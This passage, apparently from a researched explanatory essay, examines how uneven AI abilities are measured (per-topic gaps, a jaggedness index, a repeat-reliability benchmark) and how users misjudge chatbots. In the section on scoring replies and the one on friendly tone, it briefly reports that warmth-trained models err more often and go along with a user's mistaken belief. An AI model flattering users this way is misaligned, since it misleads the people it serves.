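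Rating questions on a separate scale for each demand makes some of the examiner's assumptions unnecessary. A question about an obscure disease can be hard because of the knowledge it requires and easy in every other way, so a wrong answer is little evidence about the model's reasoning. Within each scale, the method still assumes that success becomes less likely as the demand increases, but researchers can check this. If a model does worse at level 1 than at level 3, the scale doesn't measure difficulty for that model.

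### What an average leaves out

Most benchmarks report one percentage. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) describe a model that scored 54% overall on MATH, a collection of competition problems, but between 27% and 74% on individual topics. Someone who saw only the overall score would expect twice as many right answers on the weakest topic as the model would give.

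Topic labels can reveal such gaps only if someone has thought of the right topics. Bohacek and colleagues therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a program that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each responding to a particular concept. They score the model on each concept by averaging its marks over all the questions, giving more weight to questions that activate the concept strongly. For example, if the model misses a question that activates "clocks" at 0.9 and correctly answers another that activates "clocks" at 0.1, its score for clocks is 0.1.

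The same method shows which concepts a benchmark covers. Across ten common benchmarks, the best-covered concepts included English football, especially the Manchester teams. Keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for role play was among the worst covered. This is weak evidence for the suspicion that benchmarks neglect the social side of language. A sum about Manchester United's goals would count as coverage of football, although it tests addition. The researchers also used only small open models to find the concepts.

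Fang and colleagues looked for gaps in the research by sorting 15,934 papers on language models from 2023 to 2025 into 14 areas of ability. About 22% of the papers dealt directly with the meaning of words and texts and 21% with reasoning, while six areas each appeared in fewer than 2%. Their list separates literal meaning from the use of language to suit an audience, imply something or fit a social situation. A benchmark for "language" that tests only literal meaning could give a high score to a system that gets every fact right but offends the people it talks to.

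A single percentage also leaves out the set-up, which made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same benchmark with the standard harness, the software that runs a model through a test. This harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. That title overstates the harness's role, because the score also depended on the model. A company that plans to run Astra with its own software can't assume that either score will apply.

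### A single number for jaggedness

Morris and colleagues propose a way to measure how far a model's profile departs from the human one. The first step is to put different tests on a common scale:

z = (model's score − human mean) / human standard deviation

A z of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the average person. Morris and colleagues then clip z at a limit C to keep one superhuman skill from dominating the result. With C = 3, any z above 3 counts as 3 and any z below −3 counts as −3.

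The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of a model's z values across N tasks:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ(z − mean z)² ]

A model that is equally far above or below people at everything has a J of 0. Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tests. The AIME is a 15-question American mathematics contest, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from coloured grids.

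| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human mean | 6.24 | 64.2% |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: score | 13.20 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: z | 1.99 | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro: score | 14.25 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro: z | 2.29 | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z values. For Gemini 2.5 Pro this is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2, or 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro improved at both tasks, but more at the one where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weak, so its profile is smoother.

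Morris and colleagues offer these numbers to illustrate the method, and they shouldn't be taken as measurements of the two models. J depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Suppose the list had contained the one visual test and nine mathematics contests, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring a z of 1.99 on each contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro's J would have been 0.90, slightly lower than Gemini 3 Pro's on the original list, although the model hadn't changed. A developer could therefore make a model look smoother by adding tests of what it already does well.

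The human baseline matters as much. The AIME baseline comes from people who had already done well in an earlier contest, while the ARC-AGI-1 baseline comes from ordinary adults recruited online. Suppose ordinary adults would average 1 on the AIME, with a standard deviation of 1 (invented figures, but probably not absurd for such a difficult contest). Gemini 2.5 Pro's z for mathematics would then be 12.2, and its J would be 6.6 without clipping.

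With z clipped at 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro's J would be 2.01 and Gemini 3 Pro's would be 1.26. Both models would have the maximum z for mathematics, so the index would not reflect any difference between them in that subject. The limit is also a choice. Morris and colleagues suggest tying it to the top 1% of people (a z of about 2.3) or the top 0.1% (about 3.1). With the invented baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro's J would be 1.66 under the first limit and 2.06 under the second.

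An odder problem is that, at the top of the scale, a model that makes mistakes can count as smoother than one that makes none. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have z values of 2.50 and 1.57, because the AIME leaves more room above the average contestant, and its J would be about 0.47. If Gemini 3 Pro solved every visual puzzle and kept its present score in mathematics, its J would be 0.36.

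It is also hard to tell whether a J of 0.91 is high. The average of a human group has a J of 0 by definition, but individuals don't. If scores on two tests follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, the average person's J is about 0.4. Around 7% of people would have a J above Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91, and only about one in 380 would exceed Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.50. Nobody seems to have measured the actual correlation for these two tests, but an index of human-like evenness needs some comparison of this kind.

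So J is most useful for comparing successive models on a fixed list of tasks, with the same baseline and limit and the profile printed beside it. Even then, each score in the profile is an average, so a model that always fails the same questions can have the same J as one that fails at random.

### Right every time

*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark that measures a model's reliability floor, meaning how often it gets easy tasks right on every repeat and every close variant. The benchmark's 544 prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change its wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

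The exam uses several measures with confusingly similar names:

- **pass@1** is the share of single attempts that are right.
- **pass@4** gives credit for a prompt if at least one of four attempts is right.
- **pass⁴** gives credit only if all four attempts are right.
- **family pass⁴** gives credit for a family only if all four attempts at all four prompts are right. That makes 16 answers, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.
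- **family pass@4** is the share of families that a model solves at least once.

The Family Reliability Gap is family pass@4 minus family pass⁴. It compares what a model can do in at least one of four attempts with what it does in all four.

Faisal reports that each model answered every prompt six times, so the measures have to estimate the results of four attempts from six. Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass⁴ and similar measures in 2024, do this by counting combinations. There are 15 ways to choose four answers from six. If one of the six is wrong, only five of those 15 choices leave it out, so the prompt gets a third of a point. Humanity's First Exam also seems to give this kind of partial credit, since the top score of 92.4% doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 136 families.

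Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five scored 96% to 98% on single attempts and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass⁴, which requires everything to be right. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass⁴. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on family pass⁴, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. Across all 18 models, the gap between family pass@4 and family pass⁴ ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

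Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each item right, and the items are independent, its chance of getting four right is

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.89

If errors are independent, a model that gets 3% of items wrong will make at least one error in about 11% of groups of four, and it has only a 61% chance of getting 16 items all correct. Errors accumulate in the same way when a model carries out a long series of steps, unless something catches the mistakes along the way.

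The top five did much better than 61%, so their mistakes can't have been independent and must have been concentrated in particular prompts or families. Independent errors would have given GPT-6.2 Astra about 70%, far below its actual 92.4%. This is fairly good news for users, who may be able to learn which kinds of question to check. It also means testers need variants as well as repeats, because a tester who repeats only one version of a question won't find out that the model keeps failing another.

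### What the exam's numbers mean

The questions in Humanity's First Exam are easy but atypical. Kelly and colleagues started from failures that people had shared on social media, identified the abilities involved and wrote new questions to test them. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The question also had to be simple, relatable and shocking, meaning that a failure would look absurd from such a capable system.

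Selecting questions that a model has failed at least once is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes the scores a poor estimate of how often models fail at everyday tasks. Someone who tested a random sample of easy questions would probably find fewer errors. Some selected questions may not reflect a real weakness, either. If five models each tried a question four times, with a 99% chance of success on each attempt, the question would still have an 18% chance of qualifying.

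Future versions may be selected in the same way. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google is offering $50,000 in prizes to members of the public who find everyday questions that current models get wrong. If harder questions keep replacing solved ones, scores could stay level while models improve. Evaluators would have to run a fixed set of old questions alongside the new ones to show progress.

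The exam shows that leading models are less consistent than their single-attempt scores suggest, but it doesn't show that they are less consistent than people. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered every seed question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top models' 96% to 98%. The human average can't be compared with the 85.8% figure, which requires 16 right answers in a row. People get bored and miscount things, so some of them might do badly on that measure too.

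Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas, 31% misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture, and 23% miscounted objects. But 316 of the 544 prompts contain pictures, so about 58% of the errors would have involved pictures even if pictures made no difference. If all the visual errors came from those prompts, picture prompts produced at least 1.9 times as many errors per prompt as text prompts. Longer reasoning does little to help a model that has misread the colour of a letter, and Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning before answering helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols.

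Google has kept 432 of the prompts private, which protects the test against memorisation by making it harder for developers to train on them. The test's variants and repeats deal with two more of the examiner's assumptions. The test still can't show much about social signals, because the researchers wanted answers they could mark objectively.

### Scoring one task at three levels

To find out whether a single reply from a model is fitting, useful and truthful, researchers would have to score it separately for each quality. Suppose Maya's hollandaise, a sauce of egg yolks and butter, separates. She writes to a chatbot: "I feel so stupid, my hollandaise has split and they'll be here in half an hour! More heat will bring it back, won't it? I've used my last egg."

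The chatbot could go wrong at each level of this message. Maya is upset, so a lecture on technique would be unwelcome. More heat would make the sauce worse, so the chatbot has to disagree with her. The usual remedy is to whisk the sauce slowly into a fresh yolk, but she has no eggs left, so she needs another method, such as whisking in a little hot water.

A test could use volunteers, each with a split sauce, and go as follows:

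1. The volunteer sends Maya's message to the model and rates how fitting the reply is before trying the advice.
2. The volunteer follows the advice. A cook who hasn't seen the reply then judges whether the sauce is smooth.
3. Someone else receives a plain list of the reply's factual claims, without the friendly wording, and checks whether they are true and answer the question about heat.

The order matters because a volunteer whose sauce has just recovered may remember the reply as kinder than it was. Separate judges matter because a warm reply might lead a reader to score its facts more generously. A researcher who asked one person for all three scores couldn't tell how much of the agreement between the scores came from the model.

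| Fitting? | Sauce smooth? | Claims true? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | It comforts her and agrees that more heat will help |
| Yes | No | Yes | It kindly explains how to use a fresh yolk |
| No | Yes | Yes | It gives the right method after telling her off |
| Yes | Yes | No | It gives the right method and a made-up reason |

An average would score the last three replies equally, at two passes out of three, but their consequences would be very different. The second leaves Maya without a sauce, while the third only annoys her. The fourth works tonight but could mislead her later, when she applies the made-up reason to a different sauce.

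Researchers would also need to report how often a reply passes all three levels, because the separate scores don't determine this. If a model passes each level 90% of the time, it could pass all three anywhere from 70% of the time, if no reply fails more than one level, to 90%, if the same replies fail all three.

Variants of the test would show what causes a failure. In one, Maya is calm. The tone of the reply should change but what it says about heat should not, so a model that corrects only the calm Maya has the weakness that Ibrahim and colleagues found in models trained to be warm. In another, she has plenty of eggs. The remedy should change, so a model that recommends a fresh yolk in both the original and this version has missed the condition that matters, as other models did with the car wash. A third spreads her message over four turns, which Laban and colleagues found much harder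 for models from early 2025.

Researchers need to repeat each version, but nobody has to test every reply by cooking. Researchers could collect twenty replies, sort them by the method they recommend, and have several volunteers try each method. If nineteen replies recommend hot water and one recommends more heat, volunteers would test the rare bad method as thoroughly as the common good one. The final score would then weight each method by how often the model recommended it.

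A fixed message makes these comparisons fair, but real users write their own. Some volunteers should describe the problem in their own words, because the medical trial by Bean and colleagues showed how much people leave out. Another group should ask a friend who cooks, and the same three judges should score the friend's reply. Without that group, a model that rescues 60% of the sauces might look poor even though most friends would have rescued only 40%.

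Researchers can learn little about advice in general from testing it on one sauce. They would need many tasks, drawn at random from the things people ask for, including some that are easy at every level. Advice on cooking, directions and software settings is cheap and safe to try out. Trying out boiler repairs or medical advice is expensive and risky, so the judges might have to rely on experts or simulations, which weakens the test of instruction.

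When a model fails, the researchers could ask it about the missing fact on its own, as Wu and colleagues did. Here, they would ask whether a split hollandaise can be saved without an egg. If the model answers correctly, it had the knowledge but didn't use it when Maya needed it, and more cookery questions on a benchmark wouldn't have revealed the problem.

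## How users judge and rely on uneven systems

People who ask a chatbot how to fix a split sauce usually can't have cooks test the answer first. Maya, whose hollandaise has split, has half an hour and her memory of the chatbot's earlier answers. If it planned a good menu last week, she'll probably trust its advice about the sauce. She is guessing that a model that can plan menus can also rescue sauces, and her dinner depends on that guess as well as on the model's ability.

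### When people choose the questions

The makers of a benchmark decide which questions a model has to answer. In ordinary use people decide, and they tend to give a model the questions they think it can handle. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, therefore define a model's performance in use as

Σₓ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

Here x is a question, f is the model and f(x) is its answer. t(x, f(x)) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. h(x|f) is the probability that a question people give the model is x. It depends on f because people's opinion of a model affects which questions they give it. The sum is the share of right answers among the questions people give the model.

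A benchmark works the same way but uses fixed probabilities, p(x), in place of h(x|f). A model that gets everything right that another does, and more, can't score lower on a benchmark, but it can do worse in use.

Suppose one model answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. A second model also does arithmetic perfectly and can do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Users soon notice that the first model is good only for arithmetic, so they give it only arithmetic. They see the second model handle multivariable calculus, conclude that it can do all mathematics, and give it all three kinds of question. The second model can do more mathematics, but if users ask it equal numbers of each kind, it is right only two times in three, while the first model is right on every question it gets.

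The rival's users may not be worse off. Of 30 questions, 10 of each kind, the rival gets 20 right and 10 wrong. The simple model gets 10 right, and its users have to find the other 20 answers elsewhere. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful, since 20 − 10 = 10. The rival is worse only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, as it might in medicine.

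### What people infer from one answer

Vafa and colleagues call the rule behind such guesses the human generalization function, written b(x|x′, f). It gives a person's belief that a model will answer question x correctly, once the person has seen its answer to another question, x′.

Researchers ran an online survey to measure how people revise their expectations of a language model after seeing an answer. Respondents estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. In total, the researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements about questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from law and literature to tests of reasoning.

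For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. This is evidence against a strong version of the argument for uniform competence, because people evidently don't treat one success as a sign of ability at everything. They generalise between subjects that seem related, such as chemistry and metabolism. The researchers trained BERT to find pairs that were likely to change people's estimates, and showed those more often.

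BERT became fairly good at predicting when people would revise their beliefs about a model. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, it could tell which was which about 81% of the time. Its predictions also suggest that failures affect people more than successes. It gave an average 46% chance that someone would revise a belief after a wrong answer, and 32% after a right one. In one case, it predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would leave people's view of a model's chemistry ability unchanged, but a wrong answer would probably lower it.

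Vafa and colleagues then used BERT as a stand-in for people and checked its predicted beliefs against the real answers of eight models, all from 2023 or earlier. For each question, the score is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, b is the belief that it would, and α is the weight on mistakes. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. A person who cares about mistakes to degree α should rely on the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The table shows some of the results, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

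| | Relies on the model at 50% confidence | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when the penalty for mistakes was small and worst when it was very large. In the right-hand column, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted a model on questions it got wrong. GPT-4's 0.379 means that people gave it roughly a 62% chance of correctly answering questions it would get wrong. This is probably because it had usually answered the earlier question correctly, so people expected more of it everywhere, including where it was weak.

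This finding is often repeated, but the evidence for it is fragile. GPT-4 still led at 90% confidence. At 99%, all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392. The scores were based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and simulated human beliefs, so a different sample could well change the order. The individual failures are more convincing. Llama-2 (70B) correctly tracked players swapping positions in a football match, which made people more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question correctly, but it got that one wrong.

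### One ability or several?

People may expect even more uniformity from a machine than from another person. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with item response theory, the family of methods that includes Rasch's formula. In January 2023, 203 online workers each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they guessed their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI system. The study used AI systems whose real scores on each topic were close to those of the human partners, so neither kind of partner was better or noticeably more uneven.

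Participants who never learned the real scores expected, on average, an AI partner to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 and a human partner to beat them by 0.8. Others saw the real scores after each set and adjusted their guesses, mostly within the first four to six sets, but at the end they still rated a strong AI partner about 0.6 points above an equally strong human one.

Even people who saw the scores believed that an AI's abilities were much more closely correlated than a person's, although the real correlations were similar. When a weak AI partner did badly in the first round, they lowered their estimates for all four topics by about the same amount, including two that they had already rated too low. They did recognize that its ability varied by topic, since a statistical model with a separate ability for each topic predicted their guesses better than one with a single ability, but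 they underestimated how much it varied.

The feedback consisted of scores, so fluent conversation probably didn't create this expectation. It may have come from computers' reputation for being reliable at whatever they do. The AI systems weren't chatbots, and the experiment took place two months after ChatGPT's release, so people who have since used chatbots for years may expect less uniformity.

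### Judging a machine by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume that what is difficult for them is also difficult for a machine. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5 and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, and problems that were harder for people were no harder for ChatGPT.

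Researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse as problems became harder for people. Their expectations fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person, but they shouldn't have fallen at all. People also thought less of ChatGPT for failing an easy problem than a hard one, and more of it for solving a hard problem than an easy one, which would be a reasonable way for a teacher to judge a pupil.

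The complete lack of a relation between human difficulty and ChatGPT's success is unusual, though. On other tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that questions easy for people tended to be easier for models too. Someone who ignored human difficulty would therefore also misjudge most models. People go wrong by relying on it too heavily, particularly when they assume that a model that succeeds at something hard is certain to succeed at something easy.

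Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar pattern outside the laboratory with Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot that sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is as useless as advice on the best baby food, but a person might make the first mistake, while the second is much stranger.

The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents wrong answers that the chatbot Dewey had actually given. Some parents saw understandable errors, and others saw strange errors that were just as unhelpful. Afterwards, 49% of those who had seen understandable errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Only 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) went on to use the chatbot.

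It makes sense to treat a strange error as a warning about a person, since an adviser who confused car seats with baby food might be unwell. But Dewey gave very useful answers most of the time, despite such errors. Judging a model as one would judge a person can therefore lead people to trust it too much after an impressive success, or to abandon a good model after an odd mistake.

### Does a friendly answer seem truer?

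Users also see how an answer is written, and its tone may affect how much they trust its facts. Testing this requires changing the tone without changing the accuracy. Models trained to be warm don't isolate the effect of tone, because they also made more mistakes.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) compared people's agreement with a warm chatbot and a less warm one, on both right and wrong answers. People agreed more with the warm chatbot when the answer was wrong. When the answer was right, warmth made no significant difference, perhaps because people were already inclined to agree. The best predictor of agreement was how difficult people thought the question was for a chatbot, ahead of both warmth and whether the answer was correct.

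Together with the results on warmth training, this suggests that warmth can do harm both by making a model err more often and by making users more likely to accept its errors. As an invented example, suppose a model gives wrong answers 10% of the time and users accept half of them, so they end up believing a falsehood 5% of the time. If warmth raised the error rate to 20% and the share of errors accepted to 60%, the two effects together would more than double that figure, to 12%.

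The length of an explanation has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people saw questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and judged how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

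People were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal probabilities were. For a randomly chosen right answer and wrong answer, the internal probabilities favoured the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations favoured it only 59% or 60% of the time, not much better than chance. In a news release about the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), Steyvers calls the difference between what models know and what people think the models know the "calibration gap", and the difference in how well each can tell right answers from wrong ones the "discrimination gap".

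The questions in this study were unusually hard for the models, which got only 50% to 63% right, so people whose trust in chatbots came from everyday experience were bound to look overconfident. The difficulty of the questions doesn't explain the effect of length, because the same questions appeared with both long and short explanations.

People's expectations of a model can also persist after they have used it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) asked people to predict how well they would do with a chatbot on tasks such as recreating an image, and afterwards to rate how well they had done. It concludes that users' ratings reflect their expectations more than the model's performance, which would make high ratings weak evidence that a model works.

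These experiments measured beliefs and ratings, not whether a friendly tone makes people more likely to follow bad instructions. That effect seems likely, since people usually have to believe advice before they act on it, but they may be more careful when a mistake would have consequences.

### Consultants, programmers and people doing sums

The best-known evidence from real work is a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which introduced the term "jagged technological frontier". Some of the 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants in the experiment could use GPT-4. On 18 realistic tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants with access completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better work.

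On another task, the consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company. The researchers designed the task so that the spreadsheet seemed to support one recommendation but the interviews revealed a problem with it. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. A current model might solve that case easily, so the figure may not apply today. But the consultants were highly trained and working in their own field, and many still couldn't tell that this task was different.

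Other studies of real work have also had mixed results. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) cites a study in which an AI assistant made customer-support agents more productive on average, though the gains varied widely by worker and problem. Dreyfuss and Raux cite an experiment with radiologists in which, as in the medical trial with members of the public, good information from an AI system didn't ensure good decisions. The radiologists received high-quality predictions but became no more accurate, because they gave the predictions the wrong weight.

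People can also misjudge whether a model helped them. In 2025, Becker and colleagues found that AI tools slowed a small group of experienced programmers by 19%, although the programmers believed afterwards that the tools had made them faster. The study covered too limited a group and set of tools for the 19% to apply to programming in general, but the programmers misjudged the effect even though each had done tasks both with and without AI.

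Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar mistake on everyday tasks in *The efficiency-gain illusion*. They ran three experiments with 2,691 people and 24 short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and another group did them.

| | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 97.1 seconds | 41.4 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
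| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People estimated their own speed well but expected the chatbot to be twice as fast as it was. The time it saved was small enough to be due to chance, and on the easier versions of the tasks, people were about ten seconds slower with AI. Writing the request alone took an average of 48.7 seconds, even though 41% of requests were pasted from the instructions.

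Even so, people who could choose used the chatbot for 47% of the tasks, while a separate group predicted that they would use it for 33%. People may use a chatbot to check an answer or avoid thinking, as well as to save time. But avoiding effort isn't a good explanation here, because people who did the tasks alone reported slightly less mental effort than those who used AI.

### A good average can hide a poor tool

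None of this requires a model to be bad on average. Gans explains why with a bridge. The pylons are things that a model knows, and the planks between them are its guesses, which sag more when the pylons are far apart. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is

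0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

The bridge's spans average 5 metres, but the average is 6.8 metres when each span is weighted by the time a walker spends on it. Statisticians call this difference the inspection paradox. A walker who considers spans of up to 6 metres safe would accept the bridge based on the first figure but should refuse it based on the second. Doubling the number of pylons would halve every span and make the bridge safer, but the walker would still spend 80% of the time on the longer spans. Similarly, a language model can improve and remain just as uneven.

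The full version places the model's knowledge at random points along a line of possible tasks, with λ points per unit of length. The average gap between points is 1/λ, but the average gap around a randomly chosen task is 2/λ, because long gaps contain more tasks. Gans calculates that the expected squared error is 1/(3λ), twice what someone would get by using the average gap. The value of using the model for a task is

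U = 1 − σ²/q

where σ² is the expected squared error on that task and q is the amount of error the user can tolerate. The tolerance is high when little is at stake or the answer is easy to check. A perfect answer is worth 1, and doing without the model is worth 0.

If users can't tell which tasks the model is good at, using it for everything is worth 1 − 1/(3λq) per task on average, so they should use it only if q is at least 1/(3λ). If q is exactly 1/(3λ), they gain nothing. At that same tolerance and with the same model, a user who could see σ² before each task would use the model only when σ² was below q. By Gans's formula, she would gain about 0.34 per task, a third of the value of a perfect answer.

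The same problem occurs in Vafa and colleagues' example, where users didn't know that the rival model couldn't do single-variable calculus. If they had known, the rival would have been the better model for everyone.

The model shows that hidden unevenness can make a good average misleading, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Gans assumes that people's tasks fall evenly along the line, but developers work hardest on common requests. Users may therefore meet fewer gaps than Gans calculates, though people with unusual questions would meet more. The one-dimensional line also makes the gaps look easier to learn than they are, and Gans shows that learning where a system is reliable can be slow when tasks differ in many ways.

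### People who use different products

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy argued that people talk past each other about AI because they are using different products, The Decoder reports. In his account, one group judges AI by the free version of ChatGPT, while another uses models such as GPT-5.4 Thinking or Claude Opus 4.6, inside tools such as Codex or Claude Code, for professional work in programming, mathematics and research.

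Both groups may be drawing reasonable conclusions from what they have seen, but each is wrong to apply them to the other's product. Anyone who says "AI" can or can't do something should name the model and the tool. Differences between products can't fully explain the misjudgments, because the consultants and the trivia players misjudged systems they had in front of them.

Morris and colleagues, who proposed the jaggedness index, suggest comparing a model's benchmark profile with the profile its users perceive. If the two differ, users may not know how to get the model's best performance, or the benchmarks may leave out what people use it for. A third possibility, based on Karpathy's point, is that the benchmark and the users tested different products.

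### Remedies that researchers have tested

Studies so far suggest that experience does not reliably correct users' misjudgements. In the trivia experiment, sixteen rounds of feedback corrected only part of them. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks either alone or with AI, then let them choose whether to use AI for two more easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were more inclined to think that it saved time. Someone who adds two numbers with a chatbot doesn't find out how long it would have taken to do it alone, which may be why practice doesn't help. Users might learn more if they occasionally timed themselves doing the same kind of task with and without AI.

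Another remedy is to make the system seem less human. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two sets of mathematics problems:

| Problems | Success rate of people | Success rate of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Hard for people | 23% | 66% |

The best policy is to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to AI. With ten of each, this would average 14.4 right answers, compared with 13.2 from using AI for everything and 10.1 from using only people. Participants made 60 practice choices, saw the result of each, and then chose a final policy.

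For one group, the AI had a name, typed out its answers letter by letter and was described as an active helper. For the other, it was a "black box" with none of these human-like features. With the black box, 15% of people gave everything to the AI, compared with 34% for the human-like version, and 73% chose the best policy, compared with 55%.

This is a large effect from a simple change, but each group had fewer than 60 people, and the improvement in choosing the best policy only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). The lesson was also unusually easy to learn because colours marked the two sets of problems, whereas chatbot users have to work out for themselves which of their questions belong together.

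A third approach is to tell users how confident the model is in each answer, which would bring them closer to Gans's ideal user. Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", then selected the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This held for all three models, but the researchers simulated the matching afterwards and did not build a chatbot that does it.

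The way a chatbot displays its confidence may affect users' trust less than its designers hope. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) tested several indicators, including percentages, labels and sources combined with cautious wording, on questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Whether an indicator showed high or low confidence had a statistically clear but tiny effect, explaining about 0.4% of the variation in trust that remained after accounting for other factors. People's feelings about an answer depended far more on whether it turned out to be correct, but users normally learn this too late to help them decide whether to rely on the answer.

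Confidence signals also work only if the model's confidence is reasonable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict whether they would succeed at each of 1,140 programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they wouldn't. Warnings based on such predictions would appear too rarely, but they would tend to appear on the right tasks. Developers could partly correct the overconfidence by lowering all the predictions. The experiment excluded models that reason before answering, because they could have solved the tasks while making their predictions.

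Even accurate warnings don't guarantee better decisions. When the wording of the model's answers matched its confidence, participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments became better at recognising doubtful answers but answered no more of the questions correctly themselves. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. They lacked the specialist knowledge to do better and had nobody else to ask, whereas Maya could ask a friend who cooks if the chatbot warned her that it wasn't sure about her hollandaise.
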